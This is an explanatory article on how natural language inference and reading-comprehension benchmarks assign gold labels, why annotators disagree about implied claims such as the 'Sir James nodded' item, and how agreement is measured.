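# Disagreement over implied claims in reading-comprehension labels, and how benchmarks resolve it

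## What a reading-comprehension label records

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a set of test items for measuring how well an AI model understands text. Each item gives the model a passage and either a question about it or a claim to judge against it. In natural language inference (NLI), the most studied form, the model must label the claim as entailed if it follows from the passage, contradicted if the passage rules it out, or neutral if the passage does not settle it. People write the answer key, and they sometimes disagree about the right answer.

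In a passage from a novel, a character says "It's absurd but I can't help it", and then "Sir James nodded again." Given the claim that Sir James thinks it's absurd, 63 of 100 annotators (the people who supply the labels) chose entailed, 35 chose neutral and 2 chose contradicted. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) defend both of the popular answers in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, a catalogue of why annotators disagree. A man who nods at a remark probably agrees with it. But the passage reports only the nod, and people also nod to show that they are listening.

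An item's label distribution is the share of annotators who chose each label, here 63, 35 and 2 percent. A disputed item is one that competent annotators label differently.

If the claim had been that Sir James moved his head, hardly anyone would have hesitated. That is a stated claim, which the passage expresses in the same or equivalent words. The claim about his opinion is implied, because a reader needs a further step to draw it from the passage. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) treats a claim as stated if recognizing it takes only wording and grammar, such as synonyms, paraphrases and pronouns. It treats a claim as implied if recognizing it takes logical reasoning, world knowledge, or an understanding of conversational conventions or figurative language.

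Psychologists who study reading divide comprehension into finer levels, and *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2021) applies these to test questions. In its example, a princess climbs out of a tower while her mother sleeps. A reader can answer "Who climbed out of the castle?" almost entirely from the wording. To answer "Where did the princess wander after escaping?", a reader has to connect "she" with the princess and see the climb as an escape. To say what would have happened had the mother been awake, a reader has to picture the whole situation. Sugawara and colleagues place characters' goals and the author's attitude at this last level, and what Sir James thinks seems to belong there too. They judged that most existing benchmarks did not test this level well.

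### From passage to gold label

The Sir James item comes from MultiNLI, a collection of 433,000 pairs of passages and claims that Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It covers ten kinds of English, including fiction by Agatha Christie and others. Its procedure follows that of SNLI, an earlier Stanford collection of claims about photo captions, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*.

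A paid online worker reads one passage and writes three sentences about it: one that is "definitely correct", one that "might be correct" and one that is "definitely incorrect". The worker therefore writes each sentence, including the one about Sir James, to fit a label that was already set. The instructions allow the worker to use the passage and "what you know about the world".

Four workers then label each finished pair in the part of the collection used for testing. The MultiNLI team labelled one percent of these pairs themselves and paid a one-dollar bonus whenever a worker's label matched theirs. The bonus encourages care, but it also pays workers to guess which label the team would have chosen.

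The writer's label and the four later labels each count as one vote. Any label with at least three of the five votes becomes the gold label, the single answer against which researchers score models. The Sir James item received three votes for entailed and two for neutral, so its gold label is entailed. Of the pairs that Williams and colleagues checked, 58.2 percent had five matching votes, and on 5.6 percent the gold label differed from the writer's. On another 1.8 percent, no label received three votes. Those pairs stay in the published files with a dash in place of a gold label, and standard scoring leaves them out. The 392,702 training pairs did not go through the vote and carry only the writer's label.

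The published development set, which researchers use while building a model, shows all five votes beside the gold label. The designers withheld the labels for the final test set, so researchers submit their models' answers to a website for scoring. The score is accuracy, the share of items on which the model's label matches the gold label. On the Sir James item, a model gets no credit for either "neutral" or "contradicted", although 35% of annotators chose "neutral" and only 2% chose "contradicted". A model that answers "entailed" gets the same credit as it would on an item where nobody disagreed.

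Five votes are also few enough that a different group of annotators could easily have given this item a different label. If each of five annotators chose labels at the rates in the larger count (63, 35 and 2 percent), entailed would win a majority about 73 percent of the time and neutral about 24 percent. In the remaining 3 percent or so, no label would win a majority and the item would be marked with a dash.

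The votes also don't record doubt. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), who collected the 100 labels for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, told annotators who felt uncertain to choose the best category, so some of the 63 may have been nearly as unsure as the 35.

### Three forms of the task

NLI was for years a standard way to compare language models. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that announcements of large models had since almost stopped reporting NLI scores. The only major release it could find that included one was GPT-3, from 2020. The underlying judgement, whether a text supports a statement, is still central to two other kinds of test.

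Some labels record that the passage does not answer the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 such questions to SQuAD, a popular collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Paid workers wrote questions that a paragraph seemed to answer but did not. For example, one paragraph reports that some later conservation laws met "little opposition". The question is "Which laws faced significant opposition?", and the tempting wrong answer is "later laws". A model scores 1 on such a question if it abstains and 0 if it gives any answer.

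Rajpurkar and colleagues compare the task to NLI, since the model has to work out whether the paragraph entails that a given phrase is the answer. If the Sir James item were turned into a question about what he thinks of the matter, an annotator who had said "entailed" would answer "absurd", and one who had said "neutral" would mark the question unanswerable.

Here, however, a question counts as unanswerable because its writer meant it to be. An average of 4.8 other workers answered each test question, but the researchers used the majority answer to estimate human accuracy and did not change the answer key. When they inspected 100 of the questions labeled unanswerable, they found that 7 had an answer in the paragraph.

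The other surviving form checks whether a source document supports a model's summary of it. "Sir James agreed that it was absurd" would be a natural line in a summary of the scene, and an annotator would have to decide whether the scene supports it. The summary is judged against the source, even where the source is wrong about the world. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage which states that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is factually right but unfaithful to that passage.

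Their annotators marked each suspect part of a summary, labeled it and were asked to write down a reason. Two of the labels are for borderline content. "Benign" is for content that the passage does not support but that common sense or general knowledge makes acceptable, and "questionable" is for content whose classification depends on who is asked. The whole summary then takes the worst label that the annotator gave to any part of it.

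Most summary benchmarks record only a single yes or no for the entire summary, and by the usual definition one unsupported sentence is enough for a no. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether annotators follow this definition. They had five language models judge each sentence in summaries from four benchmarks, then combined the verdicts both by a strict rule, under which one unsupported sentence fails the summary, and by a plain average. On two of the benchmarks, the human labels tracked the average more closely than the strict rule for all five models. On the other two, this held for three of the five.

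The gaps were modest. With the largest judge, the correlation with human labels on one benchmark was 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the strict rule. A judge's occasional mistake also affects the strict rule more than the average, so Zhang and colleagues checked by hand that the judges' error rates were too low to explain the result. A manual review of summaries that people had approved gives more direct evidence. Of 78 sentences in them that all five models had flagged, 61 were unsupported. So for many of these summaries, the "yes" in the key records a favourable overall impression.

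Some newer benchmarks use AI models as judges. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) describes a Google test in which three AI judges read each response. A judge marks a response accurate only if every claim in it is supported by the supplied material or needs no support, and the score is the average over the three judges. The version in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses the same prompts with different judges. People wrote those prompts and were instructed to avoid analyzing tone or interpreting what an author intended. This excludes many questions like the Sir James one, though a model can still include an implied claim in its answer without being asked for one.

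### Measuring agreement and spread

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It flatters them, because two people who answered at random would sometimes match. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose two annotators judge whether each of 100 claims follows from its passage:

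| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| First annotator: no | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 75 of the 100 claims, 50 where both say yes and 25 where both say no, so observed agreement is 0.75. The first annotator says yes 55 percent of the time and the second 70 percent. If their answers were independent, both would say yes on 0.55 × 0.70 = 0.385 of the claims and both would say no on 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.135, which gives a chance agreement of 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.48.

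On a common scale, that is "moderate" agreement, but researchers do not all accept the cut-offs, as James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these statistics. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose both annotators said yes to 90 of the 100 claims and disagreed on the other ten, with each saying yes to five. They would agree on 90 percent of the claims, but chance agreement would be 90.5 percent, so kappa would be slightly below zero.

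Fleiss's kappa measures agreement among more than two annotators, based on how often a pair of them agrees. On the Sir James item, the original five votes form ten pairs, of which four agree. For SNLI as a whole, Bowman and colleagues report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.70. By label, it was 0.77 for contradicted, 0.72 for entailed and 0.60 for neutral. Annotators were least consistent about whether a caption leaves a matter open, which is also what divides the annotators of the Sir James item.

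Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, extends the same idea to any number of annotators and allows missing labels. For the table above, it is about 0.47. Bao and colleagues used it for their summaries and got 0.748 on the clear cases, those labelled either consistent with the source or plainly unwanted. When they grouped "benign" with "consistent" and kept "questionable" as a third category, alpha fell to 0.58. Both figures were measured after the annotators had discussed their differences, which raised alpha considerably. In a first round, when they worked alone, it could be as low as 0.

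Kappa and alpha describe a whole set of items. Researchers often use entropy to measure the spread of labels on a single item. If p is the share of annotators who chose a given label, entropy is the sum of −p × log₂ p over the labels, measured in bits. With three labels, it ranges from 0, when everyone agrees, to about 1.585, when the labels are equally common (Choi 2026, *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*). The Sir James item has an entropy of about 1.06 bits. Choi lists an item with more spread, where the passage is "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and the claim is that some of them are very unhelpful. For that item, 25 annotators chose entailed, 49 neutral and 26 contradicted, which gives an entropy of 1.51 bits.

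Entropy depends only on the size of each label's share. An even split between entailed and neutral has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does an even split between entailed and contradicted, although there the two groups of annotators drew opposite conclusions.

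## Rival standards for "follows from the text"

The annotators who disagreed about Sir James may all have understood the scene in the same way. Someone who thinks Sir James probably agrees with the speaker can choose "entailed" because the inference is good, or "neutral" because it is only probable. The right label depends on what knowledge a reader may add to the passage and how sure the reader has to be, which instructions often don't specify. Logicians, AI researchers and language examiners have answered these questions in at least five different ways.

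### Five standards

In formal logic, a passage entails a claim if the claim is true in every possible world in which the passage is true. A possible world is any way things could have been, so one exception, however unlikely, defeats the entailment. The passage does not entail that Sir James agreed, because he might have nodded only to show that he was listening. It does not rule out agreement either, so the label is neutral. It does entail that he moved his head, because moving the head is part of what "nod" means.

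Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, point out that this standard assumes people can fix word meanings in advance and apply them in every context. Their annotators disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. If force is part of the meaning, "swat" entails it, and if not, the label is neutral. Imagining more possible worlds can't settle this, because the disagreement is about what the word means. They add that researchers have rarely, if ever, tested language systems directly against the logical definition.

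Benchmarks have mostly used a looser standard, which Ido Dagan and colleagues published in 2006 for Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), a series of competitions between language systems. Under this standard, a passage entails a claim if "typically, a human reading" the passage would infer that the claim is "most likely true". The definition assumes a common understanding of language and common background knowledge.

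By this standard, the claim about Sir James is probably entailed. Most people know that a nod after a remark tends to signal agreement, and the inference only has to be likely. The definition also makes the label depend on what readers infer, whereas logical entailment does not depend on what anyone thinks. If 63 readers in 100 draw the inference, that is evidence that it is typical, although Dagan and colleagues' definition sets no threshold. The 35 who chose neutral would be less typical readers, but they would not have misread anything.

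The third standard is "definitely correct", a phrase from the MultiNLI instructions for writing claims. *Entailed Between the Lines* also uses it to judge claims. It sounds stricter than "most likely true", but the MultiNLI instructions don't limit the world knowledge that workers may use.

The Sir James claim is neutral if "definitely" is read literally, but three of the five original votes were for entailed, perhaps because people often call something definite when they are only confident. The dataset built for *Entailed Between the Lines* has a similar case. Diane asks whether Sophie would like to go to a party, and Sophie answers, "I am too tired." The dataset labels the claim that Sophie would prefer not to attend as entailed, even though a person can be too tired for a party and still wish she could go.

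Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, devised a fourth standard, which applies to text that an AI system writes from a source. A sentence is attributable to the source if a "generic hearer" would affirm, "with a chosen level of confidence", the statement "According to the source, [sentence]".

The sentence first has to make sense without the source. Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". The rater reads the conversation and works out the full claim, that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. The rater sees the source only after that. It gives his date of birth and the album's release date, so the claim passes, although the rater has to do some arithmetic. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at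 first, because raters who can see it may be too forgiving of an unclear sentence.

"Sir James thinks it's absurd" would fail that first step, since a rater who has not seen the passage cannot tell what "it" is. If the claim spelled this out, the rater would go on to the second step. There, the instructions say that raters should accept only what they can infer directly from the source, and the passage reports only a nod. But raters should also think like a journalist and consider whether the source's author would accept the wording as accurate. A novelist who wrote that nod may well have meant it as agreement. The demand for direct inference is more explicit, so the rater would probably answer "not fully attributable". The claim could pass at a lower chosen level of confidence.

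Rashkin and colleagues call the generic hearer a "theoretical idealization". Real raters differ in what they know and in how strictly they apply the test. In one example, a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but a reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the claim refers to the cinema versions. Rashkin and colleagues therefore collected five ratings for each item and used the majority answer.

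Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, object that the idealization hides what raters disagree about. In their example, an article reports that in 1963 the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to put on a green jacket, and that he received his sixth in 1986. An AI-written summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan who knows that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket will find the summary fully supported, but someone who knows nothing about golf will not. What a generic hearer would conclude therefore depends on whether we assume that hearer knows about golf. Ding and colleagues instead give a separate label to claims that need outside knowledge.

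The fifth standard comes from IELTS, an English exam that many people take for university entry or professional registration. The British Council sets it out in a lesson plan, *T/F/NG (and Y/N/NG) questions*. Candidates mark a statement "true" if it agrees with the information in the text, "false" if the text states the opposite, and "not given" if the text neither confirms nor contradicts it. Knowledge from outside the passage "should not play a part".

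The lesson begins with a one-sentence passage, "The Wifi code is Dublin." The statement that Dublin is the capital of the Republic of Ireland is "not given", even if the candidate knows it is true. The Sir James claim would most likely be "not given" too, since the text does not confirm his opinion.

Even this standard requires some interpretation. A longer passage in the same lesson reports that "numerous" creatures are active by day. The answer is "not given" for the statement that most animals are active by day, because "numerous" may not mean most. But the answer is "true" for the statement that naturally produced vegetables have more nutritional value. The text compares vegetables "grown in season and ripened on the tree" with those grown in greenhouses and "ripened by laser", and candidates have to infer that the first group is the natural one. A candidate could argue that taking a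 nod as agreement is the same kind of inference.

### Where the answer changes

| Standard | What the reader may add | How sure the reader must be | Sir James thinks it's absurd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical entailment | The meanings of the words | No possible exception | Neutral |
| 2006 RTE definition | Common background knowledge | "Most likely true" | Probably entailed |
| "Definitely correct" | Knowledge of the world, with no stated limit | "Definitely" | Neutral if taken literally, but the gold label is entailed |
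| Attribution | Whatever a generic hearer knows | A chosen level of confidence | Probably not attributable, once "it" is spelled out |
| True / False / Not Given | Nothing from outside the passage | The text confirms it | Most likely not given |

The standards split differently on the claim that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, which is certain but gets no support from the passage. An annotator who may use world knowledge could reasonably call it "definitely correct". In logic it is neutral, because Ireland could have had another capital and the Wifi code would be the same. It also fails the attribution test, since nobody would say "according to the passage, Dublin is the capital". The main doubt with Sir James is whether the inference is strong enough, but a stricter demand for certainty would not help with Dublin, where the doubt is whether the claim comes from the passage at all.

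The labels in a published key may therefore change if the instructions change. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 pairs from each of five datasets and showed every pair to 50 new raters, who used a slider to rate how likely the claim was to be true, given the passage. For datasets with the usual three labels, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski then divided the slider into three equal parts, for contradicted, neutral and entailed. The new majority label matched the published one for 79 percent of the SNLI pairs, 71 percent of the MultiNLI pairs, and 69 percent of the pairs from the second RTE competition, which experts had originally labelled.

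The change of standard cannot account for all of these mismatches, because the raters were different people and another way of dividing the slider could have given different labels. Still, at least 20% of labels changed in each of these three datasets.

### The debate of 2005 and 2006

Dagan and colleagues called their own definition "clearly not mature yet" and expected others to refine it. Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch, linguists at the Palo Alto Research Center, responded in 2005. According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's summary, they argued that the definition had to state how much world knowledge a reader could use and distinguish between entailment and two kinds of implicature (something a speaker suggests without saying it).

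A conventional implicature comes from a particular word. In "It's absurd but I can't help it", the word "but" suggests a contrast, although the sentence would be just as true with "and". A conversational implicature comes from the assumption that the speaker is trying to be helpful. When Sophie answers a party invitation with "I am too tired", she suggests that she isn't coming, because otherwise her reply would be odd. She could take the suggestion back by adding "but I'll come anyway", without contradicting herself.

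With this approach, instead of answering only "yes" or "no" on the Sir James item, an annotator could record that the claim is not logically entailed but can be inferred from what people usually mean by a nod. Annotators who chose "entailed" and those who chose "neutral" could both accept that description. A model's score would also be easier to interpret. If a model failed on claims that require knowledge of golf but passed on those that depend only on wording, researchers could tell that it lacked factual knowledge rather than a grasp of the language.

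In 2006, Christopher Manning, a computer scientist and linguist at Stanford, opposed rules that prescribe which inferences a reader may draw. He wanted a task that would feel natural to people without training, and argued that language systems should model the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. *Robust Textual Inference* (Manning, 2006), the abstract of a talk from April of that year, describes the task as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", using whatever common sense that takes.

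Manning argued partly from what such systems are for. If a program that collects facts about companies finds a sentence reporting that Jorma Ollila joined Nokia in 1985 and took "the helm" in 1992, it should record that Ollila has been Nokia's chief executive. Almost any reader would infer this, but a program that required logical certainty would miss it, because someone who takes the helm might be the chairman.

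Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen replied the same year, in *Circumscribing Is Not Excluding*, that one can mark an inference as dependent on world knowledge and still keep it in the test. This removes much of the apparent conflict, since the Nokia example could stay in the dataset with a note of the knowledge it requires. The two sides also agreed that "inference" was a better name for the task than "entailment", because the working definition had moved far from the logical one.

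The three linguists and their colleagues at Palo Alto also built a system that could apply more than one standard. *Precision-focused Textual Inference* (Bobrow, Condoravdi and colleagues, 2007) describes the two versions they entered in the third RTE competition, one with a strict test for entailment and contradiction and one with a looser test.

Whether annotators could draw the distinctions reliably remained in dispute. In the nod example, one annotator might treat "a nod means yes" as a convention, much like the meaning of a word. Another might count it as knowledge about how people behave, and a third might reason that the novelist would not have mentioned the nod unless it mattered. All three could agree that Sir James probably thinks it's absurd and still disagree about how they knew, so a more precise scheme could replace one disagreement with another.

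Applying a precise standard also takes training. Rashkin and colleagues employed nine full-time annotators and started with a trial of 50 to 100 items, in which the annotators justified every rating in writing. The researchers looked for common mistakes in these justifications, revised the instructions and then checked more ratings. Final agreement was moderate to high, so people without a background in linguistics can learn a fairly demanding standard, but these annotators had much more preparation than an online worker who is simply shown an item and asked what follows from it.

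Manning's approach avoids this expense and stays close to how people read. Its weakness is that judging a text "as a human would" relies on people mostly doing the same thing. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski share Manning's preference for natural tasks, but they concede that what humans do is hard to define because people differ in how they handle ambiguity and express uncertainty. They argue that a majority vote or an average is appropriate only if readers tend to resolve uncertainty in the same way. Their results, like other evidence on lasting disagreement, suggest that readers often resolve it differently.

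### Why the large datasets followed Manning

Researchers never formally settled the debate, but Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe a drift towards Manning's side. They cite the success of SNLI and MultiNLI, which prioritized natural inferences over detailed guidelines, and the renaming of "textual entailment" to "natural language inference".

Scale was probably a large part of the reason. The early RTE collections each had fewer than 1,000 pairs for development and fewer than 1,000 for testing, far too few for the neural networks that came later. MultiNLI has 433,000 pairs. Short instructions and ordinary online workers make a collection of that size affordable. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski paid their raters 30 cents for 20 pairs, and at that rate one label for every pair in MultiNLI would cost about $6,500. Trained annotators who had to identify the type of each inference would have cost far more.

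The approach also suited how researchers were building models. They hoped a network trained on enough human judgements would learn the standard without anyone having to write it down. Many also wanted models to capture what a speaker means as well as what the sentence literally says, and a strict logical standard would have left out much of the speaker's meaning.

The large datasets followed Manning in using untrained annotators and letting them draw freely on world knowledge, but replaced "most likely true" with the stricter-sounding "definitely correct". The difference hardly matters for stated claims, since a close paraphrase of the passage meets either standard. But an implied claim is often likely without being definite, and the instructions gave no rule for such cases.

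The method of collection kept most implied claims out of the "entailed" category, because a worker who needs a sentence that is definitely correct can simply reword part of the passage. *Entailed Between the Lines* estimated how many got in by training a model to tell implied claims from stated ones and running it on the entailed pairs in existing datasets. The model classified 3.7 percent of the pairs as implied in MultiNLI, 9.3 percent in SNLI, and 15.7 percent, the highest figure, in ANLI, a dataset whose writers set out to fool AI models. These estimates are rough, since human annotators disagreed with 8 percent of the model's classifications, but implied claims are a small minority even with a generous allowance for error.

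The same team then trained a model on each dataset and tested it on their own collection, where a claim like the one about Sophie and the party counts as entailed. The model trained on MultiNLI recognized 96.5 percent of the stated claims but only 52.8 percent of the implied ones. The model trained on ANLI recognized 71.4 percent of the implied claims.

*Entailed Between the Lines* takes these results as a sign that models trained on the older datasets struggle with implication, but the models could also have learned a stricter standard. A model that answers "neutral" to the claim that Sophie would prefer not to go may have missed that she was declining the invitation. Or it may have learned from MultiNLI that "entailed" is for claims that are definitely correct, and her being tired does not make this one definite. The answer lowers the model's accuracy score in both cases.

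## Kinds of implied claim that split annotators

Annotators who apply the same standard can still disagree about an implied claim. They may have different thresholds for a word like "many", or have different people or moments in mind. Jiang and de Marneffe traced disagreements to ten sources, which they grouped into three classes: sentence meaning, gaps in the instructions, and annotators' habits. The classes follow a framework that Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty proposed in 2015 for labelling tasks in general.

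### How common each source is

Jiang and de Marneffe took a random sample of 450 MultiNLI items from those that Nie and colleagues had relabelled with 100 votes each. One annotator with graduate training in linguistics worked through 400 of them, revising the categories along the way. A second annotator then learned the scheme, and both applied it to the other 50 items and to 60 more on which no label had received three of the original five votes. The 60 extra items were a check on whether the categories fitted only the items used to develop them. The annotators did not need to add any categories.

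The two linguists reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 on these 110 items, using a version that gives credit for partly overlapping answers. So even specialists with written guidelines differ somewhat about why other people disagree, and most of the counts below depend on one person's judgement.

| Source of disagreement | Class | Items, out of 450 | Share of these where at least 80 of 100 annotators agreed |
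|---|---|---|---|
| Probable inference | Sentence meaning | 165 | 13% |
| Word meaning | Sentence meaning | 124 | 18% |
| Implicature | Sentence meaning | 24 | 13% |
| Typos and fragments | Sentence meaning | 22 | 23% |
| Presupposition | Sentence meaning | 12 | 0% |
| Identity of people, things or events | Instructions | 75 | 15% |
| Claim in the form of a question | Instructions | 15 | 20% |
| Time reference | Instructions | 12 | 25% |
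| Small additions | Annotator behaviour | 51 | 25% |
| High word overlap | Annotator behaviour | 8 | 0% |

Some items have several sources, so the counts add up to 508. About two thirds of these concern sentence meaning. The annotators found no source for 11 items.

The counts describe disputed items, not NLI as a whole, because each of the 450 items received only three of five original votes for its gold label. Such a sample would rarely include a kind of implied claim that almost everyone accepts. The mix also changed between the two batches. Word meaning was the only source of disagreement for 17 percent of the items in the first batch and 29 percent in the second, where more than half of the items had no majority label.

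Two of the sources of disagreement have little to do with implied content. One is incomplete text, such as a passage consisting of the words "profit rather", where 90 of 100 annotators sensibly chose neutral for the claim that "our profit has not been good". The other is a claim phrased as a question, such as "How did you get your hands on this object?", which is neither true nor false. The instructions don't explain how to label such claims.

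### Implicature and presupposition

One passage reports that almost every souvenir shop in Egypt sells cheap papyrus, but that "some of the most authentic" is sold at the Pharaonic Village in Cairo. The claim is that the village is the only place to buy authentic papyrus. A writer who uses "some" usually suggests "not all", since one who meant "all" could have said so. A reader who accepts this implicature will conclude that other places sell authentic papyrus too, and that the passage contradicts the claim.

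But "some" is also compatible with "all", as in "Some students came. In fact, all came." A reader who sets the implicature aside will choose neutral. Jiang and de Marneffe list 41 votes for contradicted, 39 for neutral and 2 for entailed. These total only 82, so at least one figure must be wrong, but the original five votes also split, three for contradicted and two for neutral.

Implicature can be hard to identify. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, give the example of an organisation that hopes to "bring on another 25 or 35 people" when its new building opens. They classify the claim that it already has a waiting list as an implicature that some annotators will accept and others won't. The claim could equally be a guess about how organisations work, since the writer may not have meant to suggest a waiting list.

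A presupposition is something that a sentence takes for granted. The question "What changed?" presupposes that something did, which seems to conflict with the claim "Nothing changed." Of 100 annotators, 76 labeled the claim neutral, 20 contradicted and 4 entailed. The neutral label is reasonable because a question doesn't assert anything, and the person asking may be mistaken. Presupposition had the lowest agreement of the ten sources, with an average of 58 votes for the most popular label, though it had only 12 items.

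### Likely inferences and vague words

The Sir James item belongs to the largest category, probable inference. Jiang and de Marneffe call this "probabilistic enrichment", meaning that the reader adds something likely but not certain. The likelihood varies a good deal. For the passage "Oh, sorry, wrong church", 82 annotators accepted that the speaker had entered the wrong church and 17 chose neutral, presumably because the passage doesn't mention anyone going in.

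In a weaker case, the passage describes a packed restaurant that allows some people to eat their dinner off the floor. The claim is that they had to because all the seats had been stolen. Of the annotators, 57 chose neutral, 23 chose entailed and 20 chose contradicted. The crowd is a better explanation than theft, but the passage does not explicitly rule theft out.

Annotators can agree about the facts and still disagree about what a claim means when its words are vague. In one passage, a speaker complains that a venue, possibly a stadium, is "not large enough" and recalls that "they squeezed about forty thousand people in there". The claim is that the venue doesn't hold many people. Three of the original five annotators chose entailed and two chose contradicted.

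Annotators can disagree about whether forty thousand people in a stadium is "many" because neither sentence provides a standard of comparison. Forty thousand may be few for a stadium, and the speaker's complaint supports that reading, but it is a large number of people to have in one place. Each group of annotators could therefore be quite certain of its answer.

Other disagreements about word meaning depend on how closely two terms are related. For example, given that technological advances come in waves, 82 of 100 annotators labeled the claim that advances in electronics come in waves as entailed. But a pattern that holds for technology in general need not hold for every branch.

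### Which person, which time, which scene

A passage describes a building that Nur Jahan, the wife of Jahangir, built for her father, "who served as Mughal Prime Minister". Annotators labeled the claim that Jahangir served as Mughal Prime Minister. It is contradicted if both sentences refer to the same prime minister, but neutral if the two men could have held the office at different times. Jiang and de Marneffe give two different sets of counts for this item, and neither is close to a consensus. Neutral leads in one with 45 votes, and contradicted leads in the other with 66.

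Implied claims about time can also split annotators. In one example, the passage says that a park was given Corbett's name after India became independent, and the claim is that it "used to be named after Corbett". A reader who asks only whether the park has ever had that name will choose entailed. But "used to" also suggests that the name has since changed, and the passage doesn't mention a change, so other readers will choose neutral or contradicted. The votes split almost evenly, with 36 for entailed, 34 for neutral and 30 for contradicted.

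Annotators see these sentences without the surrounding text, which might have settled such questions. In *Context Breeds False Memories for Indeterminate Sentences*, Riven and de Almeida (2021) studied sentences like "Lisa began the book", which does not specify whether she began reading it, writing it or doing something else. They found that these sentences had no default interpretation in isolation, but that a suitable context narrowed the possibilities. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that adding context to NLI items might improve agreement, but they did not test this.

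Most large benchmarks deal with the problem by assuming that the passage and the claim concern the same people, things and events. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption reference determinacy. In the paper's main example, from SNLI, the passage describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the claim is that a man is driving down a lonely road. All five annotators chose contradicted, which is right if both sentences describe the same scene, since a road with a crowd beside it isn't lonely. If they describe different scenes, the label should be neutral.

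The assumption is practical, because without it hardly any claim about a particular event could be contradicted. But it causes trouble when a program has to find the passage itself. A fact-checking system might retrieve a sentence stating that "he" debuted as a director in 2009 and compare it with the claim that Sabbir Khan debuted in 2001. The sentence refutes the claim only if "he" is Khan.

Chen and colleagues collected 1,143 pairs in which the retrieved sentence probably came from the wrong Wikipedia page, but a widely used NLI model had still classified the pair as entailed or contradicted. They labelled the pairs by hand and found that 905 were neutral, 135 were ambiguous, and only 103 were actually entailed or contradicted.

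Chen and colleagues also examined 1,000 of the items that Nie and colleagues had relabelled, half from SNLI and half from MultiNLI. Nobody had told those annotators whether to assume that the passage and claim concerned the same things. Chen and colleagues judged the reference to be ambiguous in about 47 percent of the SNLI items and 46 percent of the MultiNLI items. In Jiang and de Marneffe's sample, unclear identity accounts for only 75 of 450 items, or 17 percent. These results are compatible because Jiang and de Marneffe were looking for causes of disagreement, and annotators can agree even when a reference is unclear, as they did unanimously in the race-car example.

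It is less certain how much disagreement ambiguous reference causes. Annotators chose neutral more often when the reference was ambiguous, as one would expect if some of them declined to assume a shared scene. Chen and colleagues also conclude that ambiguity makes annotators split more between contradicted and neutral, but by their own measure, SNLI annotators separated these two labels better when the reference was ambiguous. They measured how the votes for two labels correlate across items, and took a value close to −1 to mean that annotators keep the labels apart. For contradicted and neutral in SNLI, the correlation was −0.61 when the reference was ambiguous and −0.23 when it was clear.

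The correlations for entailed and neutral fit the theory better, at −0.36 for ambiguous items and −0.74 for clear ones. MultiNLI shows the same pattern, with smaller differences. But such correlations also depend on how many items of each type are in the sample, so they are a poor guide to how often two people would disagree about a given item.

### Additions that readers let pass

One passage states that 58 percent of a hospital company's beds are empty. The claim repeats the figure and adds "said the report", although the passage doesn't mention a report. Strictly, the correct label is "neutral", but 97 of 100 annotators chose "entailed".

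Annotators do not accept every small addition. One passage listed places in Israel that hire out windsurfing equipment, and the claim added that the equipment was available in Tel Aviv "all year round". Only 7 annotators chose entailed, and 93 chose neutral. When another claim changed "current history" to "current American history", 32 accepted it. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that acceptance depends on how central the addition is to the sentence. "Said the report" is an aside at the end, "American" modifies a single noun, and "all year round" changes the main statement.

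The original vote on the hospital claim was three for entailed and two for neutral. If 97 percent of annotators would choose entailed, a group of five would split that way less than 1 percent of the time. Such splits still occur by chance in a large collection, and they are overrepresented when researchers select for split votes. Nie and colleagues also screened and trained their annotators, who may have judged the claim differently from the original workers.

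An addition that nearly all annotators accept can still matter. If an AI-written summary attributes a figure to a report that the source never mentions, it has invented that attribution. A checking model trained on these annotators' labels could miss it.

High word overlap may have a similar effect. One passage says that something sounds convincing "in the mouths of the white townsfolk" of Salisbury, North Carolina, and the claim is that the townsfolk think it sounds convincing. The passage doesn't say what they think, but 68 annotators chose entailed, perhaps because the repeated words made the claim look like a paraphrase. Jayaweera and Dorr think that relying on word overlap is probably an error, but that accepting small additions reflects a real difference in how people interpret text.

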